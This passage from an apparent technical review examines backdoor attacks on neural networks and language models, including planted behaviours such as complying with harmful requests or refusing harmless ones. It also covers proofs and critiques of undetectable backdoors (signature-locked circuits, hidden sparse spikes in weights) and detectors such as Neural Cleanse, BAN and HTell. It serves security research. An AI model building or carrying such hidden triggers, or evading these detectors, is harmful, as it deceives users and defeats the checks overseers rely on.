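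Dong and colleagues tested three architectures on four datasets. In the released networks, the trigger produced the target class on at most 1.8% of images. After conversion, the rate was 40% to 99.8% for MobileNet and 78% to 99.9% for the other two architectures, depending on the dataset and on where the victim placed the first exit. The attack also works only if the triggered image exits early, which depends on the victim's confidence threshold.

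The released networks were less accurate when the trigger was present. One scored 88.8% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 67.4% on triggered ones. Dong and colleagues attribute such losses to the trigger covering part of the picture, but the trigger was a small square in one corner that covered about 5% of the image. Alternatively, the later layers may have stopped the signal from producing the target class without fully restoring the correct answer. Applying the same trigger to a clean network would distinguish the two explanations.

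### What replaces the target class in a language model

A language model has one logit for each token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, and it produces a response one token at a time. A target class would correspond to a single token, but an attacker usually wants to control a whole response. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how text backdoors developed from causing misclassifications to producing fixed sentences or text with a chosen sentiment.

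Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, studied six target behaviours:

- complying with harmful requests
- refusing harmless ones
- refusing to answer unless the prompt contains a password
- inserting a biased or fixed message
- misjudging the sentiment of a text
- giving harmful advice to users in a particular country

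In the password case, the trigger restores normal behaviour, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement. Other attackers try to raise costs, and the backdoor in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) does this by making responses longer. For models that also accept images, one target in *BackdoorVLM* (2025) is a response that treats the input as a different picture.

Measuring an attack's success rate requires a definition of success. Mahmoud and colleagues used a separate safety model to judge harmful answers, looked for explicit refusals, and checked whether other responses had the intended format. The rate therefore depends on these checks as well as on the backdoor.

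The victim can also complete the last step. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a backdoor that appears only after users train the model further on their own data. Its target behaviours include inserting advertisements and refusing harmless requests. The attacker does not need to know the users' data, but the success rate drops sharply when the users' task conflicts with the planted behaviour.

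## Can such a backdoor be undetectable? The proofs and their assumptions

Cryptographers try to prove that no efficient detector can tell backdoored models from clean ones much better than by guessing, and they state this claim as a game. They compare detectors with guessing because a detector that flags every model catches every backdoor.

### The detection game

A referee tosses a coin. On heads the referee hands the detector a clean model, and on tails a backdoored one. The detector knows how the attack works but none of the attacker's secrets, and has to guess which kind of model it received. Its distinguishing advantage is

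|2 × P[correct guess] − 1|,

which equals the gap between the rates at which it flags backdoored and clean models. A detector that flags 60% of backdoored models and 40% of clean ones guesses correctly 60% of the time, so its advantage is 0.2.

A backdoor is undetectable if, for every detector that runs in polynomial time, this advantage shrinks towards zero as the network grows. Such a detector's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, so it cannot try every possible secret.

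*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definitions of undetectability for machine learning backdoors. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if it escapes detectors that can only submit inputs and read outputs, as customers of an online service do. It is white-box undetectable if it also escapes detectors that can read every weight. Anyone who downloads a model has white-box access, so only white-box undetectability protects an attacker who publishes the weights.

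The definition also depends on which clean models the referee uses. For Goldwasser and colleagues, these are the models that a specified training algorithm produces from the same data, while Choudhary and colleagues allow any collection of harmless models. Choudhary and colleagues also require less secrecy, because the advantage only has to approach zero. Goldwasser and colleagues' general definition requires it to become smaller than one divided by any power of the network's size. An advantage of 1/log *d* approaches zero as the width *d* grows, but at a width of 512 it is still 0.16.

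### A backdoor locked with a digital signature

The black-box construction by Goldwasser and colleagues works on any classifier. It uses a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

The attacker adds a circuit to the network that checks whether part of each input is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the circuit overrides the classifier and outputs the answer encoded in another bit of the input. Otherwise, the network returns the original classifier's output. To activate the backdoor, the attacker signs the input and writes the signature into it. In the paper's example, a dishonest company trains a loan classifier for a bank and then sells customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval, such as different final digits in the amount requested.

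A detector that can only query the network would have to forge a signature to see any difference between it and the original. Even someone who has read all the weights cannot find an input on which the two networks disagree. The backdoor is also non-replicable, which means that seeing many triggered inputs does not help anyone make a new one.

However, anyone who inspects the network can see the checking circuit, so the construction does not hide the backdoor from a white-box defender. It does show that, if secure signatures exist, testing a model through its inputs and outputs can never rule out a backdoor.

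### Hiding a spike in random weights

For white-box undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to sparse PCA detection. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which data vary most. In the sparse detection problem, someone receives *n* lists of *d* random numbers and has to decide between two explanations:

- Every number is an independent draw from a normal distribution with variance 1.
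- The lists also vary along one hidden direction *v*, with only *k* nonzero entries, so that the variance along *v* is 1 + θ.

The extra variance is called a spike. Anyone who knows *v* can check for it by measuring how much the lists vary along *v*. Someone without *v* could try every set of *k* positions, but for *d* = 512 and *k* = 22 there are about 10³⁸ of them.

In the backdoor, each list is the set of weights leading into one neuron. The honest network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons with random, untrained weights, and it outputs "yes" if the neurons' average output exceeds a threshold. The attacker instead draws the weights from the spiked distribution, so they vary more along *v*. The trigger adds λ*v* to the input, which makes the neurons' weighted sums vary more. Because ReLU sets negative sums to zero, a wider spread raises the average output.

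For example, take an input of length 1 with no component along *v*, and let θ = 1 and λ = 2. The trigger increases the standard deviation of the weighted sums from 1 to 3 and the average output from 0.4 to 1.2.

The spike causes only part of this increase. In the honest network, the same trigger raises the average output to 0.89 because it makes the input longer. Ordinary inputs of length 1 all score close to 0.4, so a threshold that separates them must also be close to 0.4, and the trigger would push the output past it even without a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues offered this example to show that their method is general, and did not try to optimise it.

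The main white-box construction uses cosine functions instead of ReLU, and its backdoor is undetectable on the assumption that certain lattice problems are hard to solve. Post-quantum cryptography relies on the same kind of assumption. In both constructions, the attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A client who demanded proof of correct training would still receive a backdoored model, unless the proof also covered the source of randomness.

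### When is sparse PCA hard?

The evidence for hardness comes from another problem, planted clique. In a random graph, every pair of *N* points is connected with probability one half. The largest group in which all points are connected to each other then has roughly 2 log₂ *N* members, or about 27 for 10,000 points. If someone secretly adds a larger group, an exhaustive search can find it, but no known polynomial-time method succeeds when the group is much smaller than √*N*, or 100 for 10,000 points. The planted clique conjecture is that no such method exists.

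Berthet and Rigollet, in *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* (2013), showed that a sufficiently good fast method for a version of sparse PCA would also solve planted clique. Brennan and Bresler (2019), in *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA*, extended such results to a version very close to the one above. Assuming the conjecture, no polynomial-time method detects the spike in two cases:

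- *k* is well below both √*n* and √*d*, and θ is at most about *k*/√*n*.
- *k* is well above √*n*, *d* is at most proportional to *n*, and θ is well below 1. (This case comes from their earlier paper with Huleihel, *Reducibility and Computational Lower Bounds for Problems with Planted Sparse Structure* (2018).)

The limit *k*/√*n* comes from the error in estimating variances. If the hidden direction has *k* equal entries, the spike adds θ/*k* to the variance of each of those coordinates. With *n* samples, a variance estimate is off by about √(2/*n*). The spike therefore becomes visible in single coordinates once θ exceeds roughly *k*/√*n*, with an extra factor of √(log *d*) because the detector has to search *d* coordinates for the unusual ones.

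For a given θ, a sparser spike is easier to find because its variance is concentrated in fewer coordinates. This causes a problem for the ReLU construction. Goldwasser and colleagues state that the spike is hidden when the number of neurons is proportional to *d*, *k* is at most √*d*, and θ is bounded by a constant. These conditions allow, for example, 10,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons with *k* = 10 and θ = 1. Each of the ten spiked coordinates then has a variance of 1.1, and the estimates are accurate to about 0.014. The excess is about seven standard errors, while the largest chance deviation among 10,000 coordinates is about four, so the spike can be detected.

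*Sparse PCA via Covariance Thresholding* (2013) confirms that this coordinate-by-coordinate method works for *k* up to about √(*n*/log *d*), which covers almost the whole range in the lemma if θ stays constant. Weakening the spike to about θ = 0.1 can rescue the construction in this example, but the proof requires λ to be greater than 1/θ, so the trigger would have to be ten times as long as the input.

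Even in the hard cases, the secrecy is weaker than in most cryptography. *Subexponential-Time Algorithms for Sparse PCA* (2019) describes a large range in which detection is possible in principle but probably not in polynomial time, although some methods are much faster than exhaustive search. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that such methods prevent a detector's advantage from being negligible, so they claim only that it approaches zero.

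### The argument for trained networks

A trained network's weights do not come from a known distribution, so there is no obvious clean distribution to compare a backdoored network with. Choudhary and colleagues build one by adding noise. Their argument has five steps:

1. The reference model is the clean model with normally distributed noise added to the weights of the neurons or classes that the attacker would edit. It makes the same predictions as the clean model, so it has no backdoor either.
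2. Any sound detector must therefore call the reference model clean.
3. The backdoored model contains the same kind of noise and, in addition, a random multiple of one secret sparse direction in each edited set of weights.
4. Telling these two models apart is at least as hard as sparse PCA detection.
5. Sparse PCA detection is infeasible for the attack's parameters.

If all five hold, a detector that often flags the backdoored model must flag the harmless reference model almost as often.

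The fourth step shows by reduction that a good backdoor detector could be used to solve a sparse PCA problem. Someone with such a detector would multiply each list of numbers by the noise level τ, add it to one set of the clean model's weights, and run the detector on the resulting model. With τ = 0.1, for instance, the weights (0.3, −0.2) and the list (1.2, −0.5) give (0.42, −0.25). If the lists are plain noise, the result is exactly a reference model, and if they contain a spike, it is exactly a backdoored one, so the detector's answer solves the sparse PCA problem. This reasoning is correct for a single edited layer and the basic version of the attack, with a randomly chosen target class.

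### Is the noisy reference model a fair comparison?

The first step relies on the margin between the highest logit and the next. If these are 5 and 3, noise that moves every logit by less than 1 cannot change the answer. Choudhary and colleagues assume that nearly all ordinary images have a sufficient margin and that the attacker keeps the noise small enough. They conclude from this that the noise cannot create a backdoor.

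This argument has a gap because the margin assumption covers ordinary images but not triggered ones. A triggered image could lie close to a decision boundary, where a little noise would change its label.

In the measurements, though, the reference and original models gave the same answer on 97.2% to 99.97% of test images, and the attack's triggers had almost the same effect on both. Agreement was lowest in the small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. In that architecture, the margin condition held on only 77% to 88% of images, but most of the images that didn't meet it still kept their label.

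Eggen and colleagues object to the second step because its reference model has deliberately perturbed weights and is not a natural product of training. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the reference models do not have to be natural. Whether a model has a backdoor depends only on how it classifies inputs, so a detector that flags a harmless model is wrong however the model was made. Cryptographers often prove impossibility with artificial counterexamples like this.

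The reply defends the theorem well for detectors that must be right about every possible model, but less convincingly for a model repository. Honest developers don't normally add random noise to selected weights in the classification head before publishing a model. If a repository could recognise such noise and rejected every model that contained it, it would catch the backdoored models and wrongly reject only clean models with the same noise, which hardly anyone uploads. By the theorem's standard, this detector fails because it also flags the reference model. The theorem does not address whether anyone could recognise the noise without the original weights.

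### Is the difference a random spike?

The reduction requires the multiples of the secret direction to be independent random draws. In the experiments, Choudhary and colleagues used competitor suppression, so the size of a draw influenced which class received it. They argue that rearranging independent draws leaves their joint distribution unchanged, but this holds only if the rearrangement doesn't depend on the draws' values. For example, if two classes each receive a draw and class A always gets the larger one, A's draw averages 0.56 standard deviations instead of zero.

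The backdoored weights in the experiments therefore do not have the distribution used in the proof. This difference may not help a detector much, since the resulting shift is along the same unknown direction, but this argument is not a proof.

The direction is also less secret than the proof requires. Sparse PCA is hard when the direction is random, but in the experiments the attacker derived it from how an optimised trigger moved the features. The feature encoder is public and unchanged, so a defender can run the same optimisation to obtain candidate directions. Choudhary and colleagues reply that the optimisation gives a different result for each random starting pattern. They do not report how much the resulting directions differ, and a defender could test many candidates quickly.

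Undetectability is also harder to prove when several layers are edited, because the carrier in each layer depends on the random draws in the layer before. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a detector cannot exploit this dependence without first solving sparse PCA in the earlier layer. Their argument rules out the obvious detection method, but it does not prove that the earlier weights contain no useful information about the next carrier.

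### The condition and the reported settings

The fifth step depends on the size of θ, which here is the variance of the attacker's multiples divided by the variance of the noise in each weight. Theorem 6.5, the undetectability theorem, requires θ to become vanishingly small, as the network grows, compared with

k√(log *d* / *n*),

where *n* is the number of edited sets of weights. For ResNet-18, *d* is 512, *k* is 22 and *n* is 10, so the expression equals 22 × √(6.24/10), or about 17. Choudhary and colleagues report θ/*k* rather than θ itself. Multiplying by *k* gives these values:

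| Network | *d* | *k* | *n* | Threshold expression | θ in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional (hidden layer) | 4,096 | 32 | 39 | 15 | 4,100 to 16,400 |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 22 | 10 | 17 | 9,200 to 25,600 |
| Vision Transformer | 384 | 19 | 10 | 15 | 6,400 to 12,500 |

θ should be far below the threshold expression, but in every case it is hundreds of times larger.

This does not strictly contradict the theorem, because the condition concerns the limit of increasing width and no single network can violate it. Choudhary and colleagues note that θ/*k* does not increase systematically with width across their three architectures and call this compatible with the requirement. However, the theorem's guarantee applies only in the limit, so it gives no protection at a width of 512.

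If θ stayed at 9,200 and *k* remained the square root of the width, the threshold expression would reach θ at a width of about 48 million features. If θ instead grew in proportion to *k*, at the lowest ratio reported for ResNet-18, the expression would reach θ only at a width that takes about 760,000 digits to write. In hidden layers, the expression would never reach θ. The number of edited neurons there grows in proportion to the next layer's *k*, so the expression falls further below θ as the width increases.

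At the reported settings, a defender who has the original weights can win the game by subtracting them from the received weights, dividing by the noise level, and adding up the squares. For ResNet-18 there are 5,120 squares, so noise alone gives a total of about 5,120, give or take 100. The spike raises the total to about 97,000 on average, even at the smallest θ in the table. The theorem is supposed to hold against this defender too, since the proof allows the detector to know the original weights.

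Defenders often lack the original weights and so cannot run this test. The mathematical guarantee still fails, because it was meant to cover every efficient test.

The hardness assumption also covers stronger spikes than the results cited for it. In both of Brennan and Bresler's cases, θ is below about 1, so the spike at most roughly doubles the variance along the hidden direction. Choudhary and colleagues omit the conditions that relate *k* and *d* to the number of samples, so with only ten samples their expression permits much stronger spikes. Having fewer samples never makes detection easier, so the published results still support hardness for weak spikes, but not for θ = 17 or 9,200.

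When *k* is √*d*, as in the ResNet-18 and Vision Transformer experiments, the assumption as stated is false for networks of any size. Under the assumption, a spike is hard to detect for every θ far below √(*d* log *d*/*n*). But the sum of squares reveals a spike once θ is well above √(2*d*/*n*), which is smaller by a factor that grows with *d*. For θ well inside the gap between these thresholds, the sum of squares therefore detects a spike that should be hard to detect.

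*Sparse PCA* (2024) also describes the problem as believed to be hard below the spike strength at which ordinary PCA starts to work. For ten samples of 512 numbers, that strength is a θ of about 7. A version of the theorem restricted to weaker spikes would avoid these problems, but nobody has shown that the attack still works with spikes that weak.

### Accuracy as a detector

A defender can also measure accuracy without the original weights or any knowledge of sparse PCA. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an undetectable backdoor must leave accuracy intact, because measuring accuracy is an efficient test that would otherwise reveal it.

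On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 reference models averaged 86.8% and the backdoored ones 78.3%, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 4.3 percentage points. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, a detector that flags any ResNet-18 scoring below 85% would flag about 94% of the backdoored models and fewer than 1% of the reference models, giving it an advantage above 0.9. The three published detectors that Choudhary and colleagues tried, covered in the next section, had an average advantage of 0.12 across all the experiments.

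This test requires knowing what score to expect from the architecture and training method, and it doesn't work for every model. The attack lowered the Vision Transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.2 percentage points, which is about the sampling error with 10,000 test images. A low score also doesn't prove there is a backdoor, since the model may be badly trained. But the game is only about whether an efficient test can separate backdoored models from reference models, and for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a test of ordinary accuracy does so almost perfectly.

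### A conjecture about natural directions

The attack by Eggen and colleagues amplifies a direction that the network already uses to separate two classes. They compare the result with the weights that ordinary training produces, rather than with an artificial reference model, and acknowledge that this choice leaves them without a proof of undetectability.

The proof by Goldwasser and colleagues does not carry over, for two reasons. Trained weights are not independent normal draws, and nobody knows their true distribution. The amplified direction is also not random. Eggen and colleagues assume that a strong detector could estimate this direction and would know how strongly the attacker had amplified it.

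They still conjecture that detection is infeasible. The detector receives one set of weights and must decide whether it came from the distribution of clean models or that of backdoored ones, without knowing either distribution. Normal training also produces directions with unusually high variance, so a detector that flags them would raise many false alarms. Random matrix theory predicts how much variation pure noise should produce, but a direction that exceeds this prediction could just as well be a learned feature as a backdoor.

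This describes the defender's problem realistically and avoids the objection to the noisy reference model. However, it is a much weaker claim about security, because Eggen and colleagues' conjecture is not connected to a problem that others have studied for years, as Choudhary and colleagues' attack is. The conjecture also assumes that the defender cannot train clean models for comparison, which is reasonable for a customer who has outsourced training but not for a large company or a repository.

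The conjecture is only that settings exist for which no practical test can detect the edit. A very weak edit easily satisfies this, since an edit of zero strength is perfectly undetectable. The attacker needs settings that make the edit both undetectable and useful, but Eggen and colleagues say they have no well-defined range for its strength beyond keeping it small.

### What a poisoned backdoor cannot hide

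An attacker who can only poison training data faces a limit that an attacker who can edit weights does not. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors with many possible triggers, such as every sentence in a certain style. Blocking one trigger achieves little because the attacker can make another, so the defender needs the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. Kaneko asks whether an attacker could plant a rule that the defender cannot work out, as a cryptographic key would allow.

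Such a backdoor cannot be undetectable if information about the trigger rule enters training only through the labels. In that case, the attacker labels examples as triggers or not according to the rule, and trains a model that learns the rule from them and applies it to new inputs. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and obtain an equally good copy. If no efficient method can learn the rule, the attacker's training cannot learn it either, and the backdoor does not work. A secret key makes no difference, because it can influence the weights only through the labels.

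Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, the inputs were sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. An easy rule checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. A hard rule multiplied the numbers by 16 secret weights, added the results, divided the sum by 1,024, and checked whether the remainder was at least 512. Kaneko also tried three published attacks whose triggers are sentence structures, writing styles or patterns of word choice. The table shows how accurately the attacker's model and the defender's copy separated new triggers from other inputs. Guessing would score 50%. Each side had the same number of examples, including 10,000 triggers.

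| Rule | Attacker's model | Defender's copy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure (Hidden Killer) | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style (StyleBkd) | 79% | 80% |
| Word choice (BITE) | 90% | 88% |

With the weighted sum, the attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly but did no better than chance on new ones, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. The defender's copy was trained to answer yes or no rather than to produce the attacker's response, so the close match is not just the result of running the same program twice.

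The theorem assumes that the defender has labelled examples, but getting them is the hard part in practice. In another experiment, the trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to be present. With correct labels, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker. Kaneko then had the defender find likely triggers with an existing trigger inversion method and label them from the backdoored model's responses. This worked just as well for one or two strings but required more examples for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples.

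Kaneko states that the result concerns only reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor. A defender who does not suspect a backdoor has no labelled triggers to learn from, so a backdoor planted by poisoning the training data could still go unnoticed. The theorem also does not cover attackers who tailor the training images to the secret rule, as some attacks with correct-looking labels do.

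The theorem does not cover weight editing, because the attacker can write information into the network without passing it through labels. The signature backdoor uses this freedom fully, making triggers that no one can forge even after seeing thousands of them. The multi-stage backdoor of Choudhary and colleagues, by contrast, adds one fixed pattern to every image, so a defender who has a single triggered image and its original can recover the pattern by subtraction, except at pixels that reached the limit of the brightness range.

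## Detecting a backdoor in a finished model

A defender who receives a finished model does not know the trigger, so a detector must look for other effects of the backdoor. One class may be unusually easy to reach by changing the input, some neurons may behave oddly, or the classification head may favour the target class. Each detector relies on a trace of this kind and misses any backdoor that does not leave it.

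### Searching for a trigger

Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, is the detector that later papers most often use for comparison. It relies on trigger inversion, which means searching for an input change that sends many inputs to one class. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, write the search for a given class *t* as

minimise L(f((1 − m)x + mp), t) + λ|m|

over a pattern *p* and a mask *m*. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces that pixel. L is the loss on clean images when *t* counts as the right answer, so a low loss means that the patched images go to *t*. |m| is the size of the mask, and λ sets how strongly the search prefers small patches.

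Neural Cleanse repeats this for every class and compares the sizes. Turning an arbitrary image into a given class normally takes a large patch, but the target class of a backdoor should need one no larger than the trigger. Suppose the ten classes of a model need patches of 12, 60, 64, 66, 70, 71, 73, 75, 78 and 82 pixels. The outlier rule then works as follows:

1. The median size is 70.5.
2. The median distance from that value, called the median absolute deviation, is 5.5.
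3. Multiplying by 1.4826 makes this comparable to a standard deviation and gives a unit of 8.2 pixels.
4. The smallest patch is 58.5 pixels below the median, or 7.2 units. The usual cut-off is 2, so Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor with this class as its target.

No other class is more than 1.4 units from the median. However, the two-unit cut-off can easily flag clean models. If the patch sizes in clean models followed a bell curve, each class would have a 2.3% chance of falling more than two units below the median, so at least one class would do so in about 21% of clean models with ten classes and 63% of those with 43.

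The method assumes that the trigger is compact and works on images of every class. The first assumption fails if the trigger is a faint pattern spread over the whole image, because the mask would have to cover nearly all of it. The second fails if the backdoor applies to a single source class, because no small patch then sends all the other classes to the target. The attack by Choudhary and colleagues uses a faint pattern over the whole image. The attack by Eggen and colleagues does too, and it also applies to a single source class.

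### Detection with few images

Neural Cleanse needs the model's gradients, which a customer of an online service cannot compute. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) searches for a trigger using only the model's outputs and a small set of clean images. The defender first chooses a type of trigger, such as a patch, a blended pattern, a filter or a warp. The search starts from a random trigger of that type and repeatedly makes small random changes to it, such as changing a patch's colour, shape or position.

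A candidate trigger can be scored by its attack success rate, but this rate often stays the same after a small improvement. If a change to the trigger raises the target's probability from 10% to 30% on every image, the model's answers may not change, so the rate stays at zero. Popovic and colleagues therefore use a smoothed version of the rate that also counts partial progress. They search by simulated annealing, accepting worse candidates often at the start and rarely towards the end, so that the search doesn't get stuck at the first trigger that no small change improves. They report almost perfect detection across the attacks, models and datasets they tried.

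DeBackdoor assumes that a backdoored model has a highly effective trigger of one of the chosen types, and that a clean model does not. Popovic and colleagues accept that such a trigger may reveal an accidental weakness instead of a planted one. Accepting this makes sense for someone deciding whether to use a model in a car, but it means the search can't establish whether anyone tampered with the model. Eggen and colleagues' triggers, for instance, often fooled clean models too. The search can also miss a real backdoor, because an attacker can use a type of trigger that the defender did not include. No efficient search through inputs and outputs would find the signature-locked backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues.

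### What a certificate guarantees

Most detectors have measured success rates on known attacks but no guarantee for new ones. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) gives a guarantee for a defined set of attacks. Its detector takes one image from each class, adds random noise to it many times, and records how often the model predicts each class. It then averages these shares over the images and takes the largest. An accurate clean model with ten classes still classifies most of the noisy images correctly, so each class gets about a tenth of the predictions. A backdoored model may classify many of the noisy images as the target class, because noise sometimes moves an image towards its triggered version.

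The guarantee makes this precise. Suppose the trigger changes an image by a distance Δ, the noise has standard deviation σ in each pixel, and the target class receives at least a share π of the noisy images that contain the trigger. Then its share of the noisy images without the trigger is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. With π = 0.95 and Δ = σ, this gives 0.74. The defender sets a threshold by measuring clean models trained for the purpose, which also yields a probabilistic limit on false alarms. If the threshold is below 0.74, the detector is certain to catch every backdoor that meets these conditions.

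The certificate covers a class of attacks and does not show that a particular model is clean. It also helps the defender only when the trigger is short compared with the noise. Xiang and colleagues tested random patterns with a length of up to 0.75, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. They certified detection of 98% of the backdoors on CIFAR-10 but only 40% on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes.

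Choudhary and colleagues allow each pixel value to change by 24/255, so on a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels their trigger can have a Euclidean length of up to 5.2. Even with noise of standard deviation 1, which would obscure the picture, the guaranteed share of untriggered images assigned to the target class is less than 0.1%. The detector might still catch such a backdoor in practice, but the certificate would not guarantee it.

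### Looking for the signal inside the network

Activation clustering, from 2018, looks for a backdoor in the activations that a network's training images produce. It divides the images labelled as each class into two groups with similar activations. In a poisoned target class, one group should contain the genuine members and the other the doctored images, because the network assigns them to the class for different reasons. Popovic and colleagues list it among the detectors that need the full training set, which most people who download a model don't have. Even with that data, the method would not detect a backdoor added by editing a finished model's weights, because the attacker adds no doctored images to the training set.

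FeatureRE, from 2022, needs only some clean images. Like Neural Cleanse, it searches for a trigger, but it also constrains how the trigger changes the features. It assumes that a backdoor moves the features in a direction roughly at right angles to the feature directions of clean images, and it uses how well the recovered trigger works to decide whether the model has a backdoor. UNICORN, from 2023, is not limited to one kind of trigger. It trains a network to convert images into another representation, in which the trigger may take a simpler form, and searches for the trigger there. Both methods assume that the trigger has a compact description in some representation that the search can reach.

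An attacker can weaken this trace by making triggered features resemble ordinary ones. The latent backdoor of 2019, for example, makes them resemble the features of the target class. A simple trigger may also leave too little trace to detect. Xu and colleagues found that the detector BTI-DBF could miss ordinary BadNets backdoors because they barely stand out among the features. BTI-DBF tries to use a mask to separate benign features from backdoor features, but it doesn't penalize the mask's size, so the mask can grow until it marks every feature as benign. Adding a penalty fixed the problem.

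BAN, the detector that Xu and colleagues propose, disturbs the weights instead of the image. It multiplies the weights and bias of each neuron by factors close to 1, choosing the factors that most damage the model's answers on clean images. The resulting mistakes should be spread over many classes in a clean model but concentrated in the target class in a backdoored one, because the disturbance should also excite the neurons that lead to that class. To make this effect clearer, BAN then removes the benign features using a mask like the one in BTI-DBF, with the penalty added.

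BAN depends on a backdoored network misclassifying clean images under less weight noise than a clean network, as the toy network from earlier sections shows. Its clean image has logits of 2 for class A and 1 for class B before the edits, and 2 and 1.3 afterwards. Suppose the noise can change each neuron's weights by a fraction ε, including those of the two output neurons. The most harmful noise lowers A's logit to 2(1 − ε)² and raises B's to (1 + ε)² in the original network or 1.3(1 + ε)² in the edited one. The prediction switches to B at about 17% noise in the original network and about 11% in the edited one.

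The whole difference comes from neuron 3, which outputs 0.2 on the clean image. If a negative bias kept that neuron well below its threshold, its output would stay at zero under moderate noise, and both networks would switch at 17%. A carrier that outputs zero on clean images, even under moderate noise, therefore leaves no difference for BAN to detect. The threshold neuron in the attack by Cao and colleagues works much like this, although strong enough noise could still activate it.

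### Probing the classification head

Two detectors from 2026 examine the end of the network instead of looking for the trigger. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes HTell, which feeds random numbers directly into the classification head and records the probability of each class. In a clean model, the average probabilities should be fairly even across classes. A backdoor tends to enlarge the region of feature space that belongs to the target class, so random inputs should fall there more often. HTell reports a backdoor if any class's average probability, or a related measure for some architectures, exceeds a threshold.

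Suppose a detector feeds the last layer of the toy network three random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each hidden neuron. In the original network, A's logit is the first number and B's is the second, so each class wins half the time. In the backdoored network, the attacker has added 1.5 times the third number to B's logit, so B wins 89% of the time. This test also detects a neuron that is almost inactive on real images, because the detector sets the neuron's output directly.

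Yu and colleagues tested HTell on 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models. It identified the target class in 99.0% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.1% of the clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per model. Neural Cleanse needed more than 24 hours for one Vision Transformer with 200 classes. But in a repository where one model in 10,000 had a backdoor, HTell would raise about 211 false alarms for each backdoor it found.

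The other detector, DFBScanner, reads only the weights of the last layer. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, define 62 measures for each class, such as the average weight, the length of the weight vector and the bias. DFBScanner combines some of these into one score per class and checks whether the pattern of scores resembles the average pattern in clean models. In testing, it flagged 97.2% of 1,200 backdoored models and 1.0% of 210 clean ones.

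HTell and DFBScanner can work without images, but both require a collection of other models. Yu, Yin and colleagues set HTell's thresholds with 85 clean and 485 backdoored models, and DFBScanner's configuration set had 160 clean and 864 backdoored models. A defender with an unfamiliar architecture would have to build such a collection first. Without a trusted collection, the defender can instead use either detector to rank a group of similar models by how unusual they look. This worked well in the tests, but it requires many models of the same kind.

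### A test on edited weights

Most of the backdoors in these two benchmarks come from poisoning or from control of training, but both also include the data-free attack by Cao and colleagues, which is a multi-stage backdoor. The test used 64 backdoored and 64 clean ResNet-18 and VGG-16 models, trained on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. HTell and DFBScanner each detected all 64 backdoored models and flagged none of the clean ones.

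The two results are not independent, because the papers share most of their authors and report identical figures for the rival detectors. The rivals' results still show how much the choice of trace matters. DQ, which uses only the average weight of each class, detected all 32 backdoors in ResNet-18 but just one of 32 in VGG-16. BARBIE, which searches the later layers for signs of a backdoor, detected all 64 backdoors but also flagged 29 of the 64 clean models.

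Yu and colleagues suggest that HTell succeeds because the edits enlarge the target class's region before the final layers. A more specific explanation lies in the last step of the attack. The channel's final neuron is nearly always inactive on clean images, so Cao and colleagues can connect it to the logits with large weights without reducing accuracy. DFBScanner can detect those weights, and HTell activates them whenever a random input gives the neuron a positive value.

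An attacker can avoid leaving this trace by keeping the backdoor out of the head. Yu, Yin and colleagues tested this by training clean models, freezing their heads and then using poisoned data to plant backdoors in the earlier layers. HTell's detection rate fell to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on traffic signs, and DFBScanner's rates were similarly low, at 11.7% and 2.5%. Probing one block earlier raised HTell's rates to 92.1% and 89.3%. Yu, Fang and colleagues also suggest inspecting earlier layers.

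An attacker who edits only the head, as Choudhary and colleagues do, cannot avoid detection this way, because the attack needs the last layer to connect the signal to the target class. The latent backdoor avoids this problem because the victim trains the new last layer, but a defender could still test the model after that training.

Neither detector paper reports a test on the attacks by Choudhary and colleagues or Eggen and colleagues, both of which change the output layer. HTell may work on the multi-stage version of the Choudhary attack. After a ReLU layer, the planted carrier has only positive entries, so random positive inputs to the last layer activate it, and the target class has the largest multiple of it. How visible this effect would be depends on the size of the ordinary logits.

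It is less clear whether DFBScanner would detect a multi-stage backdoor. Its detection rate on CIFAR-10 was only 66% for a small convolutional network with a head of two fully connected layers. Yu, Fang and colleagues attribute this to the backdoor's effect being spread over several layers. Choudhary and colleagues use the same kind of head in their multi-stage tests.

### Results for the attack by Choudhary and colleagues

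Choudhary and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN on ten pairs of models, each with one backdoored model and one reference model, for each of their nine combinations of dataset and network. They report each detector's distinguishing advantage, which is the difference between how often it flags backdoored models and how often it flags reference models. They conclude that none of the three is reliable.

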